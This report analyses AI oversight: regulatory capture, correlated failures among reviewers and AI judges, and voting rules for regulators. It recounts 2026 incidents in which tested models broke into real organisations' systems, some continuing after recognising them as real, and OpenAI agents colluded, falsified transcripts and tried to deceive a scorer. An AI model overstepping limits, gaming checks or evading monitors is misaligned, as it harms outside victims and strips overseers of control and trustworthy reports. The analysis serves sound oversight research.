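In 100 articles, Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of people moving between public office and the AI industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Cédric O, for example, was France's minister for digital affairs and later became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, the French developer. In four of the ten cases, the official held a stake in a company while in office. The cases don't show how common such moves are, because nobody counted the officials who didn't move.

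The evidence is mixed on how regulators' moves into industry affect their decisions. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their final year in office. It also cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average. Both could be true, since a regulator might build a reputation for toughness early on and soften once job talks begin. A rule that takes officials off a company's files as soon as they discuss a job with it would target that final year, and would shrink the pool of recruits less than a long ban on industry jobs after leaving office.

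### Does any of this amount to capture?

Carpenter and Moss require anyone alleging capture to define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended and caused the shift. The lobbying and election figures are good evidence that the industry intended to shift policy and acted to do so, but the other requirements are harder to meet.

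Nvidia's lobbying budget grew at least sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, and its latest filing lists export controls among its topics. The White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes the reversal as one of the rewards that big spenders received. The timing is consistent with capture, but also with a president who favoured the sales for his own reasons. People who care only about the public interest also disagree about whether such sales are harmful, so anyone alleging capture would struggle to meet the first requirement as well.

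The European code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better candidate, because it can be measured against the AI Act, which promises a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Birhane and colleagues, citing a critical article by Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), report that companies took part in drafting the code and that successive drafts grew weaker until its human rights protections became optional. If the critics have described the drafts fairly, that would meet the first two requirements. But taking part in the drafting doesn't prove that the companies caused the change, and showing that they did would require comparing their submissions with each draft.

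The test is hard to apply in Washington for a different reason. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would leave AI unregulated, but a Congress that passes nothing has not departed from any standard. By POGO's account, members have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. Industry pressure could stall them, but so could honest disagreement or ordinary gridlock.

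There is also evidence against strong capture. California and New York have passed laws on the largest developers. An industry-backed network spent $8 million trying to defeat the legislator who wrote one of them, so the industry probably did not write that law for itself. The Federal Trade Commission has sent formal demands for information to Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good, which gives politicians a reason to resist the companies. But the California and New York laws let developers decide whether to release a model, a result that weak capture could also produce.

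### When companies ask for rules

Some developers want more regulation. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's political arm. Such support doesn't rule out capture, since Stigler expected industries to seek rules that keep rivals out. Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Dickinson similarly argues against early AI laws in general because he expects them to entrench established companies.

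Motives are hard to establish, so examining a rule's effects is more useful. The California and New York laws exempt small rivals, so they are a poor tool for keeping newcomers out. A mid-sized company close to the threshold might still limit its growth to stay below it.

Other requests are harder to judge. OpenAI has talked to officials about antitrust protection for companies that exchange information with competitors, Infobae reports. Developers who can tell each other about a dangerous flaw can fix it sooner. But the same protection could make it easier for them to coordinate against smaller rivals. Its effect depends largely on which information it covers and who can inspect the exchanges.

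Groups other than AI developers also have reason to capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose incomes AI may threaten. A regulator captured by lawyers might forbid a safe system from giving legal advice. Nearly all the research on AI capture looks for rules that are too weak, so it would miss an unjustified ban like this.

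### Public experts and independent money

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and non-industry funding for AI research and policy work. Both recommendations make sense given how capture works, but there is little direct evidence for them.

An agency with its own experts can check a developer's claims. Von Knebel argues that understaffed regulators depend more on the companies they oversee, and that borrowed expertise doesn't last unless the agency finds a way to retain it. He supports this with cases and reasoning but doesn't compare similar agencies that had more or fewer experts. Comparing reports on the same models by the British institute and its much less well-funded American counterpart would be a good start, but the American centre has stopped publishing. Expertise may also go unused, as in the model of soft capture described earlier.

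Governments can get expertise more cheaply by borrowing staff from companies or appointing expert panels, but both approaches have known faults. Some borrowed staff will expect to return to their companies. Canada plans to use this approach in an exchange meant to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service. Expert panels can include many industry members. The European Union's expert group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members, removed "red lines" against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its guidelines, and critics blamed industry's influence in the group.

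Independent funding could support people outside government who would otherwise depend on developers. Birhane and colleagues note that large technology companies sponsor the leading conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one that published their study. Canada's energy regulator pays non-industry groups and individuals to prepare evidence for its hearings. Von Knebel presents this as a way to put them on a more equal footing with industry, but reports no measured results. Tran and colleagues' findings suggest that money for more submissions may not be the most urgent need, since universities and civil society groups already supply more research per comment than businesses do, and agencies need staff who can understand it.

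Regulators' budgets need the same care. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's review work, and von Knebel says that this dependence has coincided with faster approvals but also more drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The association doesn't show that the fees caused the withdrawals. A levy on AI developers could go to the treasury instead of directly to the testing centre, with Congress setting the centre's budget. That would loosen the centre's financial tie to the companies but leave it dependent on politicians whose campaigns the companies and their executives help to fund.

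## Why do several overseers fail at once?

One safeguard against an overseer that might be captured or wrong is to add another, which may catch a dangerous system that the first misses. The second overseer adds less safety if the two tend to miss the same systems.

### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose three reviewers examine each model before release, any of them can stop it, and each misses 10% of dangerous systems. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of dangerous systems (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

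Engineers who assess nuclear plants distrust this multiplication, because backup pumps often share a manufacturer, a power supply or a maintenance crew. In the mid-1970s one of them, Karl Fleming, proposed a simple correction called the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into a share β (beta), which comes from a cause that disables all the components together, and a remainder that strikes each component separately. If each reviewer misses a fraction q of dangerous systems, the chance that all n reviewers miss one is about:

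βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, so β is 0.2:

1. The shared cause defeats every reviewer on 0.2 × 10%, or 2%, of dangerous systems.
2. Each reviewer misses a further 8% for reasons of her own.
3. All three miss a system through separate errors 0.08³, or about 0.05%, of the time.
4. Together, the three miss about 2.05% of dangerous systems, some twenty times the figure for independent reviewers.

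| Reviewers | All miss, if errors are independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

A second reviewer is well worth having even if it shares a cause of failure with the first, but a fourth similar reviewer adds almost nothing. However many similar reviewers are added, at least 2% of dangerous systems will get past all of them. A fourth reviewer who also missed 10% of dangerous systems, but shared none of the others' faults, would cut that share to about 0.2%.

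Extra reviewers also block more safe systems. If each reviewer independently objects to 5% of safe systems, three reviewers block about 14% of them and four block about 19%. The fourth reviewer would catch about 5 more of every 10,000 dangerous systems but wrongly block about 430 more of every 10,000 safe ones. That increase in wrongly blocked systems would be smaller if the reviewers tended to object to the same safe systems.

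These percentages are invented. Nuclear engineers can estimate β from decades of records on pumps and valves, but AI testing has no comparable record. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every reviewer, though a real one might defeat only two out of four. Later versions of the model allow for this.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Giving the same job to separate teams may not make their errors independent. In the 1980s some engineers wanted separate teams to write several versions of critical software, which would then vote on each answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, tested whether such versions fail independently.

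Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities work separately to write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

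Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their errors had been independent, the same individual failure rates would have produced only about 130. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Extra versions still reduced failures. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average. In a group of three, two programs failing together can spoil a majority vote. At least two failed together on about 37 inputs per million, averaged across all possible groups of three. If the programs' errors had been independent, that figure would have been about one.

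Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later traced the faults. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the hard parts of the problem. Others had made different mistakes that the same awkward inputs exposed. Separate teams can therefore fail together, without copying one another or even reasoning alike, if some cases are hard for everyone.

Supporters of multi-version software, notably Algirdas Avižienis, objected that the students had not followed a proper development process. Knight and Leveson themselves warned against generalising from one small program. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence, but it doesn't give a value of β for AI evaluators. Evaluators probably have more in common than the students did, because many use the same published tests and recruit from the same small field.

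### When the safeguard causes the accident

Extra safeguards can also cause accidents of their own. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He classified technologies by two properties:

- In a system with complex interactions, small faults combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see.
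- In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack or time to stop and think.

Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Adding a safeguard gives the system another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a metal plate that was a late addition meant to make the Fermi reactor near Detroit safer came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

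Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley disagreed with Perrow's pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous operations at high speed with few accidents, and credited constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of deferring to whoever knows most about the problem. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, including some that the safeguards had helped cause, and sided mostly with Perrow.

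Andrew Hopkins raised a more basic objection in 1999, that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling and that his theory covers only a small class of accidents. Hopkins thought ordinary management failings, such as ignored warnings, better explained even Three Mile Island. The theory is also hard to refute, because a long safe record doesn't rule out an accident that is inevitable but rare. It is more useful as a reason to check each new safeguard for the harm it could do than as a forecast.

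### One testing firm, four developers

In 2026 a safety test caused harm at four developers that shared a supplier, Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests how well new AI models can hack. Irregular was founded in 2023 and has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* Few organisations can do this work at the highest level. An industry executive quoted in Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* named only two others, METR and Apollo Research.

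The tests that went wrong were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated company's network and retrieve hidden information. Developers switch off some of the usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the underlying model can do. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected, and some models broke into the systems of real organisations.

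The fault came to light by a roundabout route:

- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident had a different cause, because the models had forced their own way out of a sealed environment.
- On 23 July, the disclosure led Anthropic to start searching 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in Irregular's environments, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts.
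- On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the organisations that its models had broken into.
- On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI. It also alerted Google at the end of July, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports its statement that it told all affected developers in late July.
- On 30 July, Anthropic made its three incidents public. OpenAI (2026) followed on 4 August and Meta on 5 August.
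- On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, dating from January.
- On 18 September, Google confirmed its own case, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Neither the firm that ran the tests nor three of its four customers found the fault. Anthropic found it only because another company had published an account of an unrelated accident.

### What the models did

Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database in four separate runs and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed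 anything.

OpenAI's model broke into a real website that happened to share the name of the simulated target. In early July, Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, accessed information on an outside website and changed its database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Meta told Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, that it learned of the incident from Irregular. In a letter of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta contains its models and authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

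Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and, by Google's account, withdrew each time it identified them as real. Google argued that it didn't need to tell the public because no harm had resulted, and compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) quotes Jack Cable of the security company Corridor, who replied that models were going out of bounds and "doing actual cyberattacks". The comparison is also weak because companies that run bug bounties agree to the attacks. Google did notify the authorities, according to a spokesperson in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

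### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traces the incidents to one issue that began with a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name and checked that no real company used it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. Because the test environment could reach the internet, some models attacked that site. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were also hard to spot in the logs because almost everything in a hacking test looks suspicious.

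Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests, and cited time pressure. Irregular has promised a white paper on safer testing but had not set a publication date as of November.

Anthropic's account doesn't fit a single scenario, because its first three incidents came from three different exercises and it reports a matching name in only one of them. The accounts are easier to reconcile if the shared fault was the open connection and the matching name was one of several ways models came to use it. Anthropic's fourth incident dates from January and Meta's from July, so if the same fault caused both, it went unnoticed for about six months.

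Critics have concentrated on what Irregular disclosed and when. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had already told every affected developer by then, which included Google. In its August account, Irregular said it had waited for public comments "from all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its case until September. A supplier may owe its customers confidentiality, but in this case confidentiality left the public, and possibly regulators, unable to see how far the fault had spread.

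Martin also questioned Irregular's claim that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action", because Anthropic had described one model as going to "extensive lengths". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) takes a view closer to Irregular's. It attributes the incidents to poor supplier management rather than to what AI can do, because they involved one badly configured test environment, not four companies separately losing control of their models.

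That explains why the failures coincided, but the models' behaviour also mattered. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but in September it concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A model's own restraint is therefore an unreliable safeguard once the isolation has failed.

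### What the developers shared

The incidents were a common-cause failure because all four developers used environments from one supplier and the same kind of fault caused each incident. No developer relied on another's test results, so the incidents were not a cascade like the one in which investors and regulators relied on credit ratings that turned out to be wrong.

Something closer to a cascade occurred within each developer's arrangement with Irregular. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and neither knew that the machines were connected. Anthropic's prompt repeated the assurance that there was no internet access, which no one had confirmed. This is the kind of ordinary lapse that Hopkins had in mind, and a careful company could easily have caught it by testing the connection directly before each run.

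Four developers missed it, so their checks look much less independent than they would on an organisation chart. Knight and Leveson's programmers also overlooked the same things, even though they worked separately. Deadlines may have contributed, because a developer rushing to release a model puts pressure on its staff and its testers.

Using several testing firms would limit how many developers one fault could affect, but the firms could still make similar mistakes. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran hacking tests in its own environment, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute had not told the models what limits applied to their internet use. Similarly, Anthropic's prompts for Irregular's tests had not said which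 systems were in scope. The institute's security monitoring caught the problem three days after the tests began, and staff contained it within about an hour. Better monitoring seems to have helped more here than using a different supplier.

A shared supplier has advantages too. Irregular could warn its other customers within days of hearing from Anthropic, and one repair protected all of them. Four smaller firms competing for the same few qualified testers might have shared fewer errors but each made more of their own. In the beta-factor example, three reviewers who share no faults but each miss 30% of dangerous systems would together miss 2.7%, compared with 2.05% for the original three.

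The harm in this case was visible because the models broke into real organisations and left records. An error in how Irregular scored its tests could have given four developers the same false reassurance, with no outside victim to notice. Comparing a sample of results with those of a tester that uses different tools would help find such an error, as would letting outsiders examine the records. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which it found in August while assembling transcripts for METR to review.

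## Can AI systems oversee other AI systems?

Developers use AI systems to oversee other AI systems because people can't read everything agents produce. One person would need nearly twelve working years to read the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026, at ten minutes each. Developers also use AI judges to grade models' answers and then train new models on the grades, so a judge's faults can spread to those models.

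An automated overseer has no career to protect and can't take a job with the company it oversees. But its developer is often that same company, and it may make the same mistakes as the other models in use.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options per question, random wrong answers would match a third of the time, but the models' answers matched 60% of the time on average. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random wrong answers.

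Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random choice is a weak baseline because exam writers pick wrong options that look tempting, and people working alone would often choose the same ones. That may explain the overlap, but it doesn't make a second model a better check if both models choose the same wrong option.

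Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company to mark the other models without an answer key. A judge accepted wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't recognise right answers to questions it would have got wrong. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a judge might underestimate how much a stronger model knows, which could lead to that model being wrongly approved.

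Two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right:

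1. Independent models would both be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8).
2. They would both be wrong on 4%, and would pick the same wrong option on a third of those, or 1.3%.
3. Expected agreement is therefore about 65%.
4. If the two models actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. Independent models would score 0.

The full version also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.

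Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others on 8,707 hard exam questions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable Llama model 67% correct. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84 across the judges. Part of this reflects accuracy, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the team controlled for accuracy.

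They then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They could not show that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it worse. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

A follow-up with newer models found much the same. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

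effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. It was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli had deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

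### Grading one's own work

AI judges also tend to favour their own output (self-preference). *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for it. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them. Later work found that models also favour the output of other models from the same family.

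Khullar and colleagues tested ten models and found that they tended to rate actions as safer or more correct when the actions appeared to be their own. A strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, but the researchers ruled this out by keeping the action the same and changing only where it appeared. In some trials the action appeared in the conversation as the model's own, and in others it appeared in a new conversation as material from the user. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve computer code that had followed malicious instructions when the code appeared to be their own. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

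The bias also made the ratings less useful. The chance that a model rated working code higher than faulty code was 99% when it rated the code in a new conversation, but 89% when it did so in the same response where it wrote the code. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

Developers can easily avoid much of models' bias toward their own work by having the model review that work in a new conversation. They also need to test a monitor on its own live output. The bias was weak or absent when models rated work by people or other models, so tests on ready-made examples can make a monitor look better than it is. Models can also deliberately evade monitors, which a test on ordinary mistakes would not reveal.

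A new conversation does not remove the developer's own interest. A developer that grades its systems with its own model chooses the judge, writes its instructions and decides what counts as a pass. Its staff can try several versions of the judge and keep the one that flags the fewest problems, perhaps honestly believing that the others were oversensitive. Rost uses the term "self-referential opacity" for cases where the system being overseen is also part of the oversight.

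Using a rival's model would reduce the conflict of interest but would do less to reduce shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies. A developer may also have good reasons not to send a rival the output of an unreleased model.

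### People who defer to the machine

Monitors usually pass what they flag to people, whose job is to catch the machine's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He concluded from earlier experiments that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. They often accept a machine's bad advice (automation bias), and they are often wrong when they overrule the machine. Green also argued that promising human oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable and lets agencies avoid responsibility for them.

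Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A real product with so many errors would soon lose its users' trust, but people may be even less alert to a system that is almost always right.

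*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat the better of the two on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of it where the AI outperformed people. This is discouraging for plans to have people supervise systems more capable than themselves. But the experiments mostly measured average performance, and a human reviewer who lowers it slightly might still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster.

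Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. AI developers could show this by planting known faults among the cases their reviewers see and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outside overseers already depend on AI. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI says it meant to isolate most of the agents from one another, but they shared a service for installing software, and some began using it as a message board.

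*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put this check in place, so the attack grew largely out of a mistaken belief about an automated overseer.

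Two of the investigators work for METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, for Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. To read them all during those visits, each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day.

The investigators "heavily" delegated the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". According to Mother Jones, the report states that such agents have much worse judgement than human researchers, and Greenblatt wrote that their output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Semafor quotes him as half-jokingly calling the work a "slop-vestigation", from "slop", slang for poor AI-generated material. The AI classifier was so bad at distinguishing attempts to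 deceive the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators merged the two categories.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI gave them unusually high usage limits. This suggests that at least some of the analysis ran on OpenAI's models. If so, the tools may have shared blind spots with the agents under investigation. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators saw was a small test.

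The findings are still useful. In a thread archived by The Code, Greenblatt wrote that the team had mapped out the overall story and had no strong reason to think its AI tools would sabotage the work. He expected such investigations to get harder. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months.

The agreed scope of the investigation left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so it can't explain why the company's own oversight failed to prevent the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, notes that by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies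 from inviting outsiders. This is a mild form of the pressure that leads to capture, and they deserve credit for disclosing it.

### When overseers can no longer judge

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that several checks fail together once overseers can't judge what they oversee. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, he divides accountability into three parts:

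- Transparency means that overseers can see what a body did and why.
- Answerability means that the body has to justify its decisions to them.
- Sanction means that they can impose consequences.

In ordinary institutions, strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. A central bank may reveal little of its reasoning, but legislators with staff economists can question its governors, compare inflation with the target and replace the leadership.

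Rost then imagines a system far more capable than its overseers. They could read its records but not understand them, and its explanations might convince them even when false. They might still have the power to shut the system down, but they would not know when to use that power, and the system might find a way around it. All three checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge, so losing that ability is a shared cause of failure, like the one in the beta-factor model.

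The argument is theoretical and concerns a single superintelligent system with a formal role in government, although Rost thinks the pattern applies wherever AI systems outgrow the tools for understanding them. It is weakest on sanctions, which he concedes are the most tractable part. A regulator can shut down a system that has caused visible harm without understanding how it works. But overseers can't rely on harm being visible, since organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had failed to notice the break-ins.

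The Hugging Face investigation suggests that overseers gradually lose the ability to judge. The investigators had unredacted transcripts and staff who answered their questions, so transparency and answerability were fairly good. The main limit was their own ability to assess the material, but they still reconstructed the main events.

### Could models from different makers check one another?

Rost accepts that several systems checking one another might avoid some of these failures. If people can't judge a developer's model, perhaps a rival developer's model can, and the rival has no reason to protect a competitor. This works only if the checking model is capable enough to judge the other model and makes different mistakes from it.

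Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model judged which answer was better in 400 pairs for which the researchers had a reference answer. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In a group of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three models from Google (0.40). The errors of much weaker models, which anyone can download and run, were barely correlated with those of the leading models (0.07), but the weaker models were right only 66% of the time.

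These averages give a rough idea of how useful a checker would be. If the original judge and the checker have error rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong on this share of cases:

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

When one leading model checks another's judgments and each has an error rate of 8%, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The checker therefore repeats about 60% of the original judge's errors and catches the other 40%.

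| Checker | Share of the judge's errors it catches | Share of correct verdicts it wrongly disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate model with independent errors | 92% | 8% |
| Leading model from another company | 40% | 4% |
| Much weaker model | 55% | 33% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |

A leading model from another company is a useful checker because it catches two-fifths of the errors and raises few false alarms, but it is much less effective than its accuracy suggests. The weaker model catches more errors but disputes a third of correct verdicts, so people would have far more cases to review. It is only slightly better at catching errors than a coin toss, whose errors are independent of any model's, so independence is of little use without accuracy.

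Voting has the same problem. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to the six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the eleven did slightly better than the three (71.3% against 68.0%).

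The measured correlation among leading models may be too high, because some of the reference answers may be wrong. If 3% were wrong, good judges would all appear to err on the same 12 pairs, out of only about 32 apparent errors each. Hossain and colleagues changed some reference answers at random and found little effect, but they tested this on the weaker models, which make many more errors of their own.

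None of these studies of shared errors tested judges on finding misconduct by agents. Goel and colleagues point out that checking work is sometimes easier than doing it, so models may do better at this task. But an agent's record is much longer than an exam answer, which could make them do worse.

Mutual checks also fail if the models cooperate. In the Hugging Face incident, agents running on at least two OpenAI models helped one another cheat, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One of those models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Hossain and colleagues used as a judge. All the agents came from one company and had similar goals, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' models would cooperate.

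Hossain and colleagues recommend using about a hundred cases with trusted answers to measure which judges tend to fail together. In up to 28% of their comparisons, treating the judges' votes as independent made one system look significantly better than another when a sounder test did not. A trusted set would help developers avoid such mistakes only on questions that people can settle, but developers most need automated overseers for questions that people can't.

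## Does dividing authority among several bodies help?

Two agencies that examine the same AI system will sometimes disagree about whether it is safe. The rule for settling these disagreements affects safety as much as the number of agencies does.

### Who has to say yes

Suppose two independent bodies each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous systems and wrongly block 10% of safe ones.

- If both must approve, a dangerous system gets through only when both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A safe system needs two correct verdicts and gets them 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the pair wrongly blocks 19%.
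- If either may approve, the figures swap. The pair wrongly approves 19% of dangerous systems and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones.
- If two of three similar bodies must approve, at least two have to be wrong to cause an error of either kind. That happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

The rules differ more once somebody captures one of the bodies. A developer that captured a body would want it to approve everything, while a business rival, or a politician with a grudge against the developer, would want it to block everything. Each cell below gives wrongful approvals first and wrongful blocks second.

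| Rule | All bodies honest | One body approves everything | One body blocks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% / 10% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% / 19% | 10% / 10% | 0% / 100% |
| Either of two may approve | 19% / 1% | 100% / 0% | 10% / 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% / 2.8% | 19% / 1% | 1% / 19% |

Requiring approval from both bodies protects the public from a developer that captures one of them, but it also lets anyone who captures either body block every system. Of the four rules, only majority rule withstands both kinds of capture, although one error rate rises to 19%.

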